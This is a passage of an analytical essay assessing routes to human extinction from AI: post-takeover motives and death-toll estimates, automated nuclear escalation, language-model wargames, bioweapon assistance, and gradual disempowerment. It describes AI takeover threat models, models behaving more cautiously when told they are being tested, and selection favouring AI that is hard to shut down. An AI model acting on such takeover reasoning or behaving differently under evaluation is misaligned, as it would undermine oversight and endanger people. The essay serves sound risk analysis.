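If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 5, the threshold is 70 ÷ 95, or about 0.74. An AI that values next year's income at three quarters of this year's would therefore let people keep enough to go on working. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan. He warns that developers who build short-sighted AI, hoping to make it less interested in power, could make a powerful system more likely to plunder. Together with Greenblatt's point about hurried AI, this suggests that short-sightedness could make a takeover less likely but more deadly if it happened.

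In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People could produce only what they needed to live on, leaving almost nothing to steal. If the AI were patient enough, it would then pay them in advance for further work. Otherwise it would ignore them, and they would survive at subsistence level.

The weak point is the assumption that s is smaller than T, meaning that the AI gets less after robbing people than it could by taxing them. If it could replace the miners with machines, it might get 40 a year from the same mines. The threshold would then be 70 ÷ 60, or about 1.17. Since δ can't be higher than 1, the AI would do better to take everything at once, however patient it was.

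Thompson relies partly on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. A superintelligence might leave the zinc to people and spend its own time on harder problems. Yudkowsky objects that this principle assumes both parties will go on existing. It doesn't guarantee that workers can produce enough to pay for their own food and land. Horses could still pull carts after the car was invented, but their work often didn't earn enough to pay for their hay.

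We think Yudkowsky is right about the long run, while Thompson's argument is more useful for the time when an AI still depends on human workers. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of natural selection. Selection can favour good behaviour if AI systems sometimes fail and people prefer to restore the well-behaved ones. But this advantage is much less secure once AI systems can keep multiplying while the human population declines.

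Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them only through something like pollution. He suggests humanity might bribe it to stop, but people would have little to offer such an AI.

Rivalry between AI systems helps people in Thompson's model, because the systems compete for what people produce and so have a reason to keep them alive. If the systems were competing for land and energy instead, people would be in the way and the rivalry might kill them, as it might in Christiano's model.

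An AI with no use for human labour might still keep people alive to protect its reputation. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors*, an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that an ASI could never rule out meeting another civilisation, which might see an AI that had killed its creators as a threat. The killing couldn't be undone. The essay acknowledges one serious problem with this argument: faking evidence of healthy humans might take fewer resources than looking after real ones. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store records of people's brains and sell them to aliens, but he thinks most such outcomes would involve what he would call death.

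### Putting numbers on it

Greenblatt turned his reasoning into probabilities, all of them conditional on misaligned AI having taken over. He thought it about 85 percent likely that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, whether because it cared about them or because somebody else would reward it. He put the chance that a slight motive would not be enough at around 20 percent. This gives 0.85 × 0.80, or about a 70 percent chance that slight concern exists and protects people from industrial growth. He then made small adjustments for the chance that the AI cared much more than slightly, or did not want to expand quickly. His estimates for the three reasons were:

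| Reason for killing | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| By-product of industry | 15 percent | 25 percent chance that a large share of people die, including the cases of extinction |
| Wish to harm people | 4 percent | 8 percent chance of many deaths |
| Winning or keeping power, if industry does not cause extinction | 5 percent | About 25 percent of people die on average |

Combining these, he estimated a roughly 25 percent chance of extinction. If humanity survived, he expected about 35 percent of people to die on average. The expected share of people who die is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half of everyone alive at the time.

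His definitions differ a little from the strict meaning of extinction. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them into very different people without their consent, but not if they willingly become digital copies. He also counts an extinction only if the takeover causes it within 300 years.

Greenblatt called these "pretty low-effort notes", and his estimates have changed over time. Earlier, in the discussion below Soares's essay, he had given a 50 percent chance that an AI would kill more than 99 percent of people after a takeover and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone, which made the chance of extinction after a takeover about 33 percent. He later lowered the first figure to perhaps 20 percent. After publishing the notes he became more pessimistic again, raising the chance that industrial growth would kill a large share of humanity from 25 to perhaps 35 percent.

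Greenblatt's result depends most on his estimate of an 85 percent chance that the AI would care slightly about people, which is easy to dispute. A reader who commented on the notes put the chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent, mostly because of possible dealings with aliens. They argued that developers skilled enough to make an AI care about people in the right way would probably also have prevented the takeover, so a takeover would be evidence that the AI didn't care. If we replace 85 percent with 12 percent, the chance that this slight concern protects people from industry falls from about 70 percent to about 10 percent.

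This objection has some force, but it assumes that concern for people is hard to produce. A slight concern could appear by accident in an AI whose developers had failed at nearly everything else. It would only have to make the AI spend a billionth of its resources on keeping people alive after taking over, so it could matter even if it was too weak to prevent the takeover.

John Clark Levin, who replied to Greenblatt in 2026, expects the outcome to be much closer to all or nothing. People would fight back if they saw the oceans starting to boil, so an AI willing to let billions die would soon have a reason to exterminate the rest. Hospitals and armies can keep deaths low while they work, but deaths can rise steeply once they fail. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few accidents kill about half the passengers.

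Levin gave a 29 percent chance of either extinction or a tiny remnant of humanity living in zoo-like conditions. He gave an 8 percent chance that superintelligence would kill between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it would kill fewer than 1 percent. These three figures add up to 100 percent, so they must include futures in which no takeover happens. Levin's 29 percent is therefore not directly comparable to Greenblatt's 25 percent, which applies only if there has been a takeover.

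Levin did give one figure that is conditional on takeover, an expected death toll of about 89 percent. He didn't show how he got it, but we can reproduce it by counting the 29 and 8 percent as takeovers, counting none of the 63 percent, and assuming that half of all people die in the middle group:

(29 + 0.5 × 8) ÷ (29 + 8) = 33 ÷ 37 ≈ 89 percent

On the same assumptions, the chance of extinction or near-extinction given a takeover is 29 ÷ 37, or about 78 percent. The chance of extinction alone would be lower, because the 29 percent includes futures with a few survivors.

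This calculation leaves out takeovers that kill hardly anyone. If 20 of the 63 percentage points were such takeovers, the chance of extinction or near-extinction given a takeover would fall to 29 ÷ 57, or about 51 percent. Levin's reasons for doubting that an AI would kill half of humanity are fairly good, but we can't infer from them how often it would kill almost nobody.

### From takeover to extinction

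Suppose, just for illustration, that the chance of a takeover is 10 percent. Multiplying it by Greenblatt's 25 percent and by the 78 percent derived from Levin gives:

- 0.10 × 0.25 = 2.5 percent
- 0.10 × 0.78 = 7.8 percent

The answers differ by a factor of three whatever the chance of a takeover, but the gap in percentage points grows with that chance. At a 50 percent chance of takeover, the answers would be 12.5 and 39 percent. None of these figures includes extinction without a takeover.

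Greenblatt doesn't think moderate disagreements of this kind should change what people do, because a takeover would be terrible even if everyone survived it. Christiano thinks the chance of billions of deaths is unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 percent. But another participant in his exchange with Soares pointed out that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. It matters a great deal to them whether a warning that everyone will die is accurate.

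## How could people using AI bring extinction about?

AI could also contribute to extinction without seizing power, because people could use AI systems that follow orders to kill. Critch and Tsimerman tell a story for each kind of human killer on their decision tree: a state, another institution and a small group of individuals. Only the story about individuals allows for literal extinction, because it ends with "most or all" humans dead.

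### Governments with automated armies

In the story about states, countries no longer need foreign trade because they have robots and cheap solar power, so they have less to lose from conflict. Armies replace soldiers with drones, and AI systems take over command because people can't direct tens of millions of machines at once. Leaders who want to look tough write "red lines" into the drones' instructions. When one country crosses a line, another country's drones attack immediately, and that attack crosses more lines. Leaders who want to stop are afraid of looking weak. The fighting grows into a global war that kills nearly everyone.

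Suppose that every counterattack is g times as large as the attack that provoked it. After n exchanges, the attacks have grown by a factor of:

g^n

If g is 1.5, the attacks are about 3,300 times as large after 20 exchanges. Governments that took a day over each response would have almost three weeks to stop the escalation, but machines that took ten minutes would leave them a little over three hours. If g is 0.9, the attacks shrink to about an eighth their original size, however fast the machines are. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that fast responses escalate a conflict only if the triggers overreact, which Critch and Tsimerman assume they do. Governments could program milder responses, though they might not dare to if they expected a rival to take advantage.

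The weakest step is the one from a war between machines to the death of nearly everybody. Drones built to fight other drones have no obvious reason to hunt civilians, especially in countries that stayed out of the war. Killing on that scale would also take an enormous number of weapons. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, considered whether swarms of autonomous weapons could kill even a million people across several regions, and thought it unlikely in the near future. They cite an estimate by Anthony Aguirre that a small lethal drone might cost as little as $100. If half the drones fail and delivery doubles the cost, an attack that causes 100,000 casualties costs:

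100,000 × 2 × $100 × 2 = $40 million

At that rate, and counting every casualty as a death, killing 8.2 billion people would take 16.4 billion drones and about $3.3 trillion. People bought around five million consumer drones in 2020. Production has grown greatly since then because of the war in Ukraine, but 16.4 billion is more than 3,000 times the 2020 figure. Robots that build more robots could eventually make that many drones possible, and the story assumes highly automated factories.

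Maas and colleagues are more worried about nuclear weapons. Like the RAND team, they consider AI in launch decisions, false information and attacks on command systems, and they add that hackers might try to provoke a war between two other countries. They also describe three less direct dangers:

- Faster warfare could leave leaders too little time to think.
- AI failures in connected systems, such as power grids, could spread to nuclear command.
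- Drones that could track submarines might make a government fear losing its nuclear weapons unless it fired first.

Keeping AI out of launch decisions would remove only one of these dangers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. However, the Soviet Union set a precedent for weaker control when it built Perimeter, a system that could launch its arsenal almost automatically if sensors detected an attack and contact with the Kremlin was lost. A few human operators remained part of the system.

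Leaving decisions to humans may not offer much protection if AI shapes the information they see. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis.

An arms race would add to these dangers. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) examine competition between the United States and China. Neither side can measure the other's AI as easily as it can count missiles, so both could go to war believing they had a good chance of winning. A country might also attack for fear that its rival was about to gain a decisive lead. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure protecting a nuclear arsenal. Rendall and colleagues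 answer that the fear of losing their arsenals could by itself make governments quick to fire. They don't think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence, so they want the United States to avoid provoking a race.

These arguments are good reasons to expect a higher risk of nuclear war, but RAND found that such a war would leave survivors, and that finding applies whether or not AI helped to start it.

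### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how three language models behaved as the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was accidental.

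The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level. Tactical weapons are for use on the battlefield, and strategic ones are for use against the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 percent | 64 percent | 0 percent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 percent | 29 percent | 7 percent |
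| GPT-5.2 | 64 percent | 36 percent | 14 percent |

The percentages are based on only 14 appearances per model, so one game changes them by about 7 points. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but simulated accidents twice turned its already extreme actions into all-out war. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in every game with a deadline, but in only 17 percent of games without one. The models had eight ways to make a concession but never used any, even when losing.

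League and Dawson (2026) got a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and could propose any move instead of choosing from a list. With no set objective, the players found ways to avoid war, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. But when the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in more than one way, so they can't say which difference mattered. Their result suggests that the orders an AI receives could matter as much as its general tendencies, and governments do order their forces to win.

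Larger tests have used single questions instead of long games. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varying the countries and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, but threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent. When the researchers asked a model the same question five times, it gave the same answer each time for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options three times as often for North Korea as for the United States, though this may partly reflect real differences in policy.

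A leader who asked twice could therefore get opposite advice. The researchers did not put the same questions to human experts, so we can't tell whether people would be more consistent or more cautious.

Another problem with testing is that models may behave differently when the prompt reveals that they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. When he added one sentence saying that they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. The chance of winning had the most influence on 17 of the models before he added the sentence, and civilian deaths had the most influence on 12 afterwards. A reassuring test result may therefore not predict what a model would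 advise in a real crisis, although the experiment doesn't show that the models were being deceptive.

Matlin (2026) concludes in *Position* that wargames with language models can expose failures but can't establish that a system is safe to use. We agree, and we think they also can't establish how likely a real war is. These experiments tested models on their own, but a human leader with AI advisers is more likely.

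### Companies with armies of robots

Critch and Tsimerman's story about institutions begins with companies whose robots can mine, manufacture and build more robots without outside help. Legislatures can't agree on how to regulate them, and employees become more loyal to their company than to their country. When foreign spy drones enter a company's site, the company destroys them, then attacks drone bases in the foreign country without permission. The company's government sends in the police, the company replies with a secret cyberattack, and the government responds with military force. Other robotics companies fear the same treatment, and civil wars break out around the world.

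In one scenario, a company secretly develops a biological weapon, along with a vaccine for its staff. When a government attacks another company, the first company releases the weapon everywhere and tries to trade the vaccine for its own safety. The attempt fails, and most people die within months.

The release is the least convincing step. Executives who wanted to stay alive would do better to reveal the weapon and threaten to use it, because once the disease was spreading, every government would have a reason to seize the vaccine and destroy the company. People under attack do make terrible decisions, but releasing the disease would defeat the executives' own purpose.

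The vaccine is also a reason to doubt that this story could end in extinction. If it worked, the staff would survive, with robots to grow their food and repair their machines. Humanity would die out only if the vaccine failed or something else killed the staff later.

An earlier step is doubtful too. A company building an army would need land, electricity and computer chips for years before it became self-sufficient, and a government could cut these off. In the story, no government does so because legislatures are deadlocked the whole time. That could happen in one country, but it is harder to believe that it would happen in all of them, and Critch and Tsimerman accept that authoritarian governments would probably take over their robotics industries. We have much less evidence about this route than about military escalation, since no company commands such a force and no experiment has tested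 how one would behave.

### Individuals who want mass death

Very few people want to kill everyone, and very few people have the skills to attempt it. At present, the two groups may hardly overlap. If N is the number of people who could make a weapon capable of mass death, and q is the share of people who would want to use it, then the expected number who have both the skill and the wish is:

N × q

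Suppose 30,000 people have the skill and one person in a million has the wish. The expected number of people with both is 0.03, so there is probably nobody. If AI gave the same skill to 300 million people, the expected number would be 300. These invented figures assume that experts are as likely as anyone else to want mass death. If long training and watchful colleagues tend to keep people who want it from becoming experts, AI would make an even bigger difference by letting them skip the training.

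Critch and Tsimerman's story about individuals gives another reason q might rise. In it, people use realistic simulated worlds to commit atrocities for fun and compete over who can do the worst. Talk of destroying humanity becomes normal, and some people start to mean it. Some want to punish humanity for past crimes, and others think ending human life would end suffering. They practise a worldwide attack in simulation until they have fixed every mistake, then carry it out.

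The rehearsal is the weakest step, because a simulation includes only what its makers know about the world. Rehearsing can correct mistakes in the plan but not mistakes in the simulation. Governments could also use simulations to prepare their defences.

Several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The decision to add safeguards doesn't show how much the models would help. The report also finds that AI may give substantially more assistance than the internet alone, but calls for larger studies to confirm this. Developers publish their results in varying detail and sometimes withhold sensitive ones. Experts also disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or makes trained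 people more efficient. If it mainly helps trained people, N would grow much less.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on a set of biology tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Of the people with AI, 5.2 percent completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant.

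So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. When Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range makes a tenfold increase very unlikely for these models and users, but is compatible with anything from a slight decrease to more than a doubling. The models' safety filters were off, so they didn't cause the low success rate. But much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, and the trial didn't measure how much those would help.

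*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how governments might respond to a pandemic caused by a virus generated with AI, describes ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, the virus escapes by accident, and governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. Participants disagreed about whether AI would make existing biological threats somewhat worse or change them completely, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on dangerous people. Their highest priority was better surveillance and early warning. The exercises show what experts would want in such a crisis but don't measure how likely it is.

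Helping someone start an outbreak is also far from causing extinction. If a plan depends on several steps, and AI makes one of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole plan becomes 1.4 times as likely to succeed. A chance of one in a million would become 1.4 in a million. AI could help with several steps, and more people might try. But the attackers would still have to infect isolated communities, and RAND could not see how they would do that. Expertise in biology does little to help with this, and a small group has far fewer ways than a government to search for survivors. We therefore think the evidence on biological assistance supports concern about a terrible pandemic much more strongly than concern about extinction.

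### Obedient AI and its owners

Efforts to prevent an AI takeover could make some of these human dangers worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (*Misalignment or misuse?*, 2025) point out that an aligned AI with the power to dominate humanity would do what its owner wanted, and the owner might want to rule the world. Reliable obedience makes such a plan possible, because nobody can carry out a long and complicated project with a system that keeps pursuing other goals.

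The tradeoff can be written as a simple sum. Let a be the chance that a very powerful AI obeys its owner. Let t be the chance of catastrophe if it doesn't, and m the chance of catastrophe if it does. The total risk is:

(1 − a) × t + a × m

Making the AI more obedient reduces the total as long as m is smaller than t. For extinction, m is probably much smaller, because nearly all owners would want themselves and their families to live. Even a tyrant who killed everyone else would survive. For disempowerment, m and t are much closer, because a dictator with an obedient superintelligence could permanently deprive everyone else of power. Someone who cared only about extinction would therefore have a stronger reason to favour obedience than someone who also feared dictatorship.

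Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment methods plausibly increase the risk of misuse, but they don't think this is inevitable. An AI with the goal of protecting people from harm, for example, could refuse its owner's order to attack. But such an AI might also refuse to be corrected. If its developers had given it a slightly wrong idea of harm, the risk of a takeover would return.

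Today's models refuse many dangerous requests, but Bengio and colleagues warn that many safeguards have not been thoroughly tested. People can also download open-weight models and remove their safeguards. Companies can instead restrict the most dangerous tools to users they have checked. This should help against terrorists, who would otherwise be among millions of anonymous customers. But restricting access does nothing to restrain the company or a government that takes over the company, and it means fewer people control the most powerful systems.

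Another reply is that defenders will have AI too. Bengio and colleagues expect it to help detect diseases and develop vaccines and drugs, and describe other defences that don't depend on controlling the models, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and reducing the spread of infections indoors. Attackers may have the advantage of surprise, and a vaccine takes time to manufacture and distribute even if an AI designs it in a day. But defenders only have to protect enough people for humanity to recover, so defences too slow to stop a pandemic could still prevent extinction.

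Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung emphasize good governance and control methods that restrict what an AI can do even if it is misaligned. These could reduce the risks of both misuse and misalignment if the AI's owner can't switch the restrictions off. Somebody outside the company would have to enforce them, and in an arms race that would probably be a government with its own reasons to want them removed.

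## Could humanity die out without anyone intending it?

People could also lose control of their future peacefully, by leaving more and more of their work and decisions to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could leave people without influence over the economy or the state, and eventually unable to feed themselves. This could happen without any AI system planning a sudden takeover or anyone wanting people dead. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* therefore treats it as a danger that would remain even if developers could build AI systems that never scheme or seek power.

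### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will. People influence them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human labour and thought, and this dependence protects people in a way that is easy to overlook because it has always been there. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even a selfish ruler has a reason to keep most people alive and reasonably content.

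If AI could do all the work that rulers now need people for, rulers would lose one reason to treat people well. A government that got its revenue from data centres could ignore a strike, and one with automated police would not have to worry that officers might refuse to fire on a crowd. People could still vote and shop, but without wages they would have less money to spend and less leverage over the government.

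Culture has depended on people in a similar way. Ideas that killed their followers tended to die out with them, so the ideas that lasted were mostly compatible with staying alive and working. If AI systems produced most of what people read and watched, and exchanged ideas with each other, that limit would no longer apply. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay that rejects much of the paper, calls this "a great point".

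Kulveit and colleagues expect that as people lose influence in one area, they will lose it faster in the others. People who have lost their wages have less political influence, so they find it harder to get laws that protect their income. If the culture around them comes to see human judgement as slow and unreliable, they may not even ask for such laws. But links of this kind could also help people keep their influence. Voters who are still powerful can tax AI companies, and the money helps them stay powerful.

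### The pressure to hand decisions over

A company that waits for a manager to approve each decision could lose customers to one that lets AI decide at once. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. This order makes the early steps toward handing decisions to AI easy to take, because the person who adopts the assistant gains from it and still appears to be in charge.

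Suppose that N rivals can each hand their decisions to AI. Each one gains b by doing so but causes total harm c, which all N share equally. It pays a rival to hand over if:

b > c ÷ N

If each of 20 companies can gain 1 by handing control to AI, and doing so causes a harm of 10 shared equally among them, each company bears only 0.5 of the harm it causes. All of them therefore hand over control, and each gains 1 but suffers 10. If there were only two companies, each would bear 5 of the harm it caused and would refuse. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the number of rivals and on anything that raises the gain from handing over control, such as the fear of losing a war.

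Delegation does not have to disempower people. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules or take the authority back. *Who's in Charge?* also says that deferring to an AI is not harmful in itself, and examines whether it leaves people with a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that are not really their own.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people could lose the ability to take decisions back. Each time officials let a system bypass them, they get less practice in judging such matters, until they lack the expertise or the standing to challenge it. They keep their votes and titles, but these no longer give them any control over decisions. The paper describes an imagined world of about 2049, so it offers a mechanism but no measurements.

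### Which AI systems would spread?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that competition would also change the AI systems themselves. Natural selection occurs whenever individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems could meet all three conditions, since companies build many different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

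Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it behaves in ways that help it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. An AI told "don't break the law" has fewer options than one told "don't get caught breaking the law", so the second may earn more and be copied more often. Similarly, a company can switch off a system that does one isolated job more easily than one that runs the payroll, the warehouse and the phones. After some years, more of the systems still running would be hard to remove, even if nobody had designed them that way.

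Even a small advantage can be enough for selfish systems to become the majority. If they start as 1 percent of the total and multiply 10 percent faster than the others in each generation, they become the majority after about 49 generations. For software, that could take less than a year. But if people also find and delete a fifth of the selfish systems in every generation, their growth relative to the others falls to 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 per generation, and they slowly disappear.

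In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich make a version of this objection by comparing AI development to the domestication of animals, in which people decide which animals breed. Developers, like breeders, can select for docility and obedience, so even ruthless competition between companies need not produce selfish AI. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

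In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises by itself in an open environment. They think AI capable of true Darwinian evolution may emerge soon and could be dangerous well before it reaches human intelligence. In a statement from the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, Müller warns that such systems would be "particularly hard to control". Boudry replied in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the ecosystem scenario is further away than the paper suggests. But Boudry also concedes that evolved nuisances can be hard to eliminate, since people have eradicated only one infectious human disease, smallpox.

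We think domestication describes today's AI better than wild evolution does, because companies still choose which models to train and sell. But breeders can select only for traits they can observe, so if a model behaves well mainly when it is being tested, developers who keep the best-behaved models will select for good test results. Developers also give up some control over selection whenever they let AI do more of the work of building its successors.

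Selection of this kind might lead AI systems to serve people badly, but it doesn't explain why anyone would die, since a selfish system could spread widely by being useful to its owners.

### From lost jobs to lost farmland

Critch and Tsimerman tell a story that ends in mass death without anyone intending it. Language models take over business correspondence by 2026, and customers come to prefer them to human staff. Humanoid robots become common from 2027. They are patient and good at keeping secrets, so many people think of them as friends, and by 2028 or 2029 people widely debate whether they deserve moral rights. Some countries grant them rights similar to those of humans, and some ban people from owning the most intelligent ones. Politicians come close to promising that they will do whatever their AI advisers recommend, and in some places AI systems hold office.

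In 2030, fleets of robots join the workforce as legal persons. They soon do nearly all paid work and outnumber people as both customers and voters.

In this scenario, people lose influence first and start dying only when farming becomes less profitable than covering the land with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines. Food runs short, and in some regions the machines' industry also poisons the environment. People protest, but they have no economic or political power. Some turn to violence, and the machines kill them "as pests". Within a few years after agriculture is abandoned worldwide, most of the remaining people have starved or died from other side effects of the machine economy.

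The dates are already too early, but the argument doesn't depend on them. The killing of the protesters is a bigger problem because it looks intentional, so it fits the paper's category of unintended killing rather badly, while the starvation fits much better.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a similar step, in which AI takes people's jobs and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, which helps explain how this could happen in a rich world. People are relatively disempowered when their share of wealth and influence shrinks, though they may be better off than before, and absolutely disempowered when they struggle to meet basic needs.

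Relative decline can turn into absolute decline through things that nobody can make more of, such as land. Suppose that the economy grows by 30 percent a year, that people's share of all income shrinks by 20 percent a year, and that land rents rise as fast as the economy. People's income then changes each year by a factor of:

1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04

After 20 years, people have a little more than twice as much money, but land costs 190 times as much, so their income would rent only about 1.2 percent as much land as before. If food still needed the same amount of land, they would starve even though they had more money.

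For this to kill people on a large scale, several things would have to be true at once:

1. Machines would have to want nearly all usable land, including the poor land where people could still grow something.
2. Nobody could produce cheap food with much less land, although AI had transformed every other industry.
3. Wages, investments, benefits and charity together would have to bring people less than the price of food.
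4. No government or rich owner would set land aside or pay for food.
5. People who farmed for themselves would have to lose their land too, through debt, taxes or force.

The second condition is hard to reconcile with the rest of the story. An economy that can cover continents with solar panels and robots could probably also grow food in tanks or stacked greenhouses. The fourth condition is also hard to meet. At $1,000 per person, feeding 8.2 billion people would cost $8.2 trillion a year. That is a serious expense today, but it would be less than 1 percent of an economy ten times as large as today's. The robots in the story have pledged to donate their earnings to charity, and Critch and Tsimerman don't explain why none of the money is spent on food.

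Who owns the land matters even more than its price. Rent goes to the owner, so if machines bid up the price of farmland, the people who own it become immensely rich and can certainly afford food. Horses could lose their livelihood completely when cars arrived because they had never owned the fields. As long as some people own land or shares, rising rents lead to terrible inequality, and perhaps to mass starvation, but not to extinction. In the story, ownership passes to machines through the laws that make robots legal persons, so we regard those laws as a more important turning point than the loss of jobs.

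Wealth gives less protection from pollution, because rich landowners and subsistence farmers breathe the same air. The RAND team's reason for ruling out an accidental build-up of potent greenhouse gases would no longer hold if people could see the readings but had no authority over the factories. Of the two causes of death in Critch and Tsimerman's story, pollution seems to us more likely to reach the last survivors, though the machines would need a reason to use such chemicals in enormous quantities and no reason to preserve the climate.

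### Could owners and voters keep control?

The critical essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which its author describes as very rough notes, argues that human ownership would last. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, companies can make more AI systems so quickly that competition should drive wages down to the cost of running the systems, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50 percent and give the money to people. The author sees no competitive reason to let an AI own property, because a human owner could leave all decisions to the AI and still keep the profits.

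This is a strong reply to the claim that people would automatically lose their wealth, but the point about wages is weaker than it looks, because AI systems that spend everything they earn on running costs still buy electricity, chips and sites for data centres. A vast number of them could push up the price of land and energy even with no savings. As in the farmland example, the people who own those sites would benefit, but everyone else might not.

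*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents, relies more on politics. It expects people to keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. It also suggests that taxes might distort the work of AI systems less than the work of people, because an AI may have no clear preference for leisure. It adds that governments could give the revenue to people who had lost their jobs.

But a government also needs a reason to do this. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a future state funded by AI revenue to states funded by oil, which depend less on their citizens' work and so have less reason to look after them. It proposes that governments tax AI use before they reach that point. The comparison is useful, but the paper is wrong that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many Venezuelans are very poor, but Saudi and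 Omani citizens are not generally destitute, and their governments have spent oil money on public jobs, subsidies and services while allowing them little political power. Oil states therefore show that governments can rule without much consent from their citizens and still feed them, which makes them better evidence that people could lose power than that they could die out.

Even oil states need some human workers, soldiers and officials, so they don't fully show what happens when a government needs nobody. Their people can also move to neighbouring countries. If every country replaced its workforce with AI at about the same time, people who left a bad government might find that no other government wanted them either.

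*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose power, but doubts that the last few would. A handful of countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps dozens of people control them. With reliable AI advisers, these people would foresee the danger and have strong reason to agree on limits. The essay estimates that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. At worst, it argues, the leaders could wait in a bunker while their AI systems competed, then take control of what the systems had won.

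The number of leaders matters for the same reason as the number of companies in the earlier formula. With only a few rivals, each bears much of the harm it causes, so agreement should be easier. But leaders often ignore good advice, and some might knowingly accept a bargain that gave them a century of wealth and power and left everything to their AI afterwards.

The essay also argues that AI probably couldn't stay slightly misaligned for long. Millions of very capable systems would be working on alignment for years while people gradually lost power. Systems aligned enough to help should make their successors better aligned, while systems misaligned enough to sabotage the work would pose the danger of an ordinary takeover. The essay describes one way slight misalignment might last. Many companies compete to sell AI systems that flatter their users and play down long-term risks. Customers adopt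 beliefs that justify what they are already doing, for example that an AI's own projects are as worthwhile as anyone else's. People who want honest advice become a shrinking minority. The author found this version more convincing than expected.

*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a reply by a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author, supports giving everyone an AI representative that understands their interests and argues for them, but denies that this is enough. The reply argues that purely economic solutions ignore where human preferences come from. If culture has persuaded people to want something harmful, a faithful representative will help them get it. People with more money could also buy better representatives, and reckless people could let theirs act with less supervision, so giving everyone a representative might still leave power very unequal.

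### Many small harms and one shock

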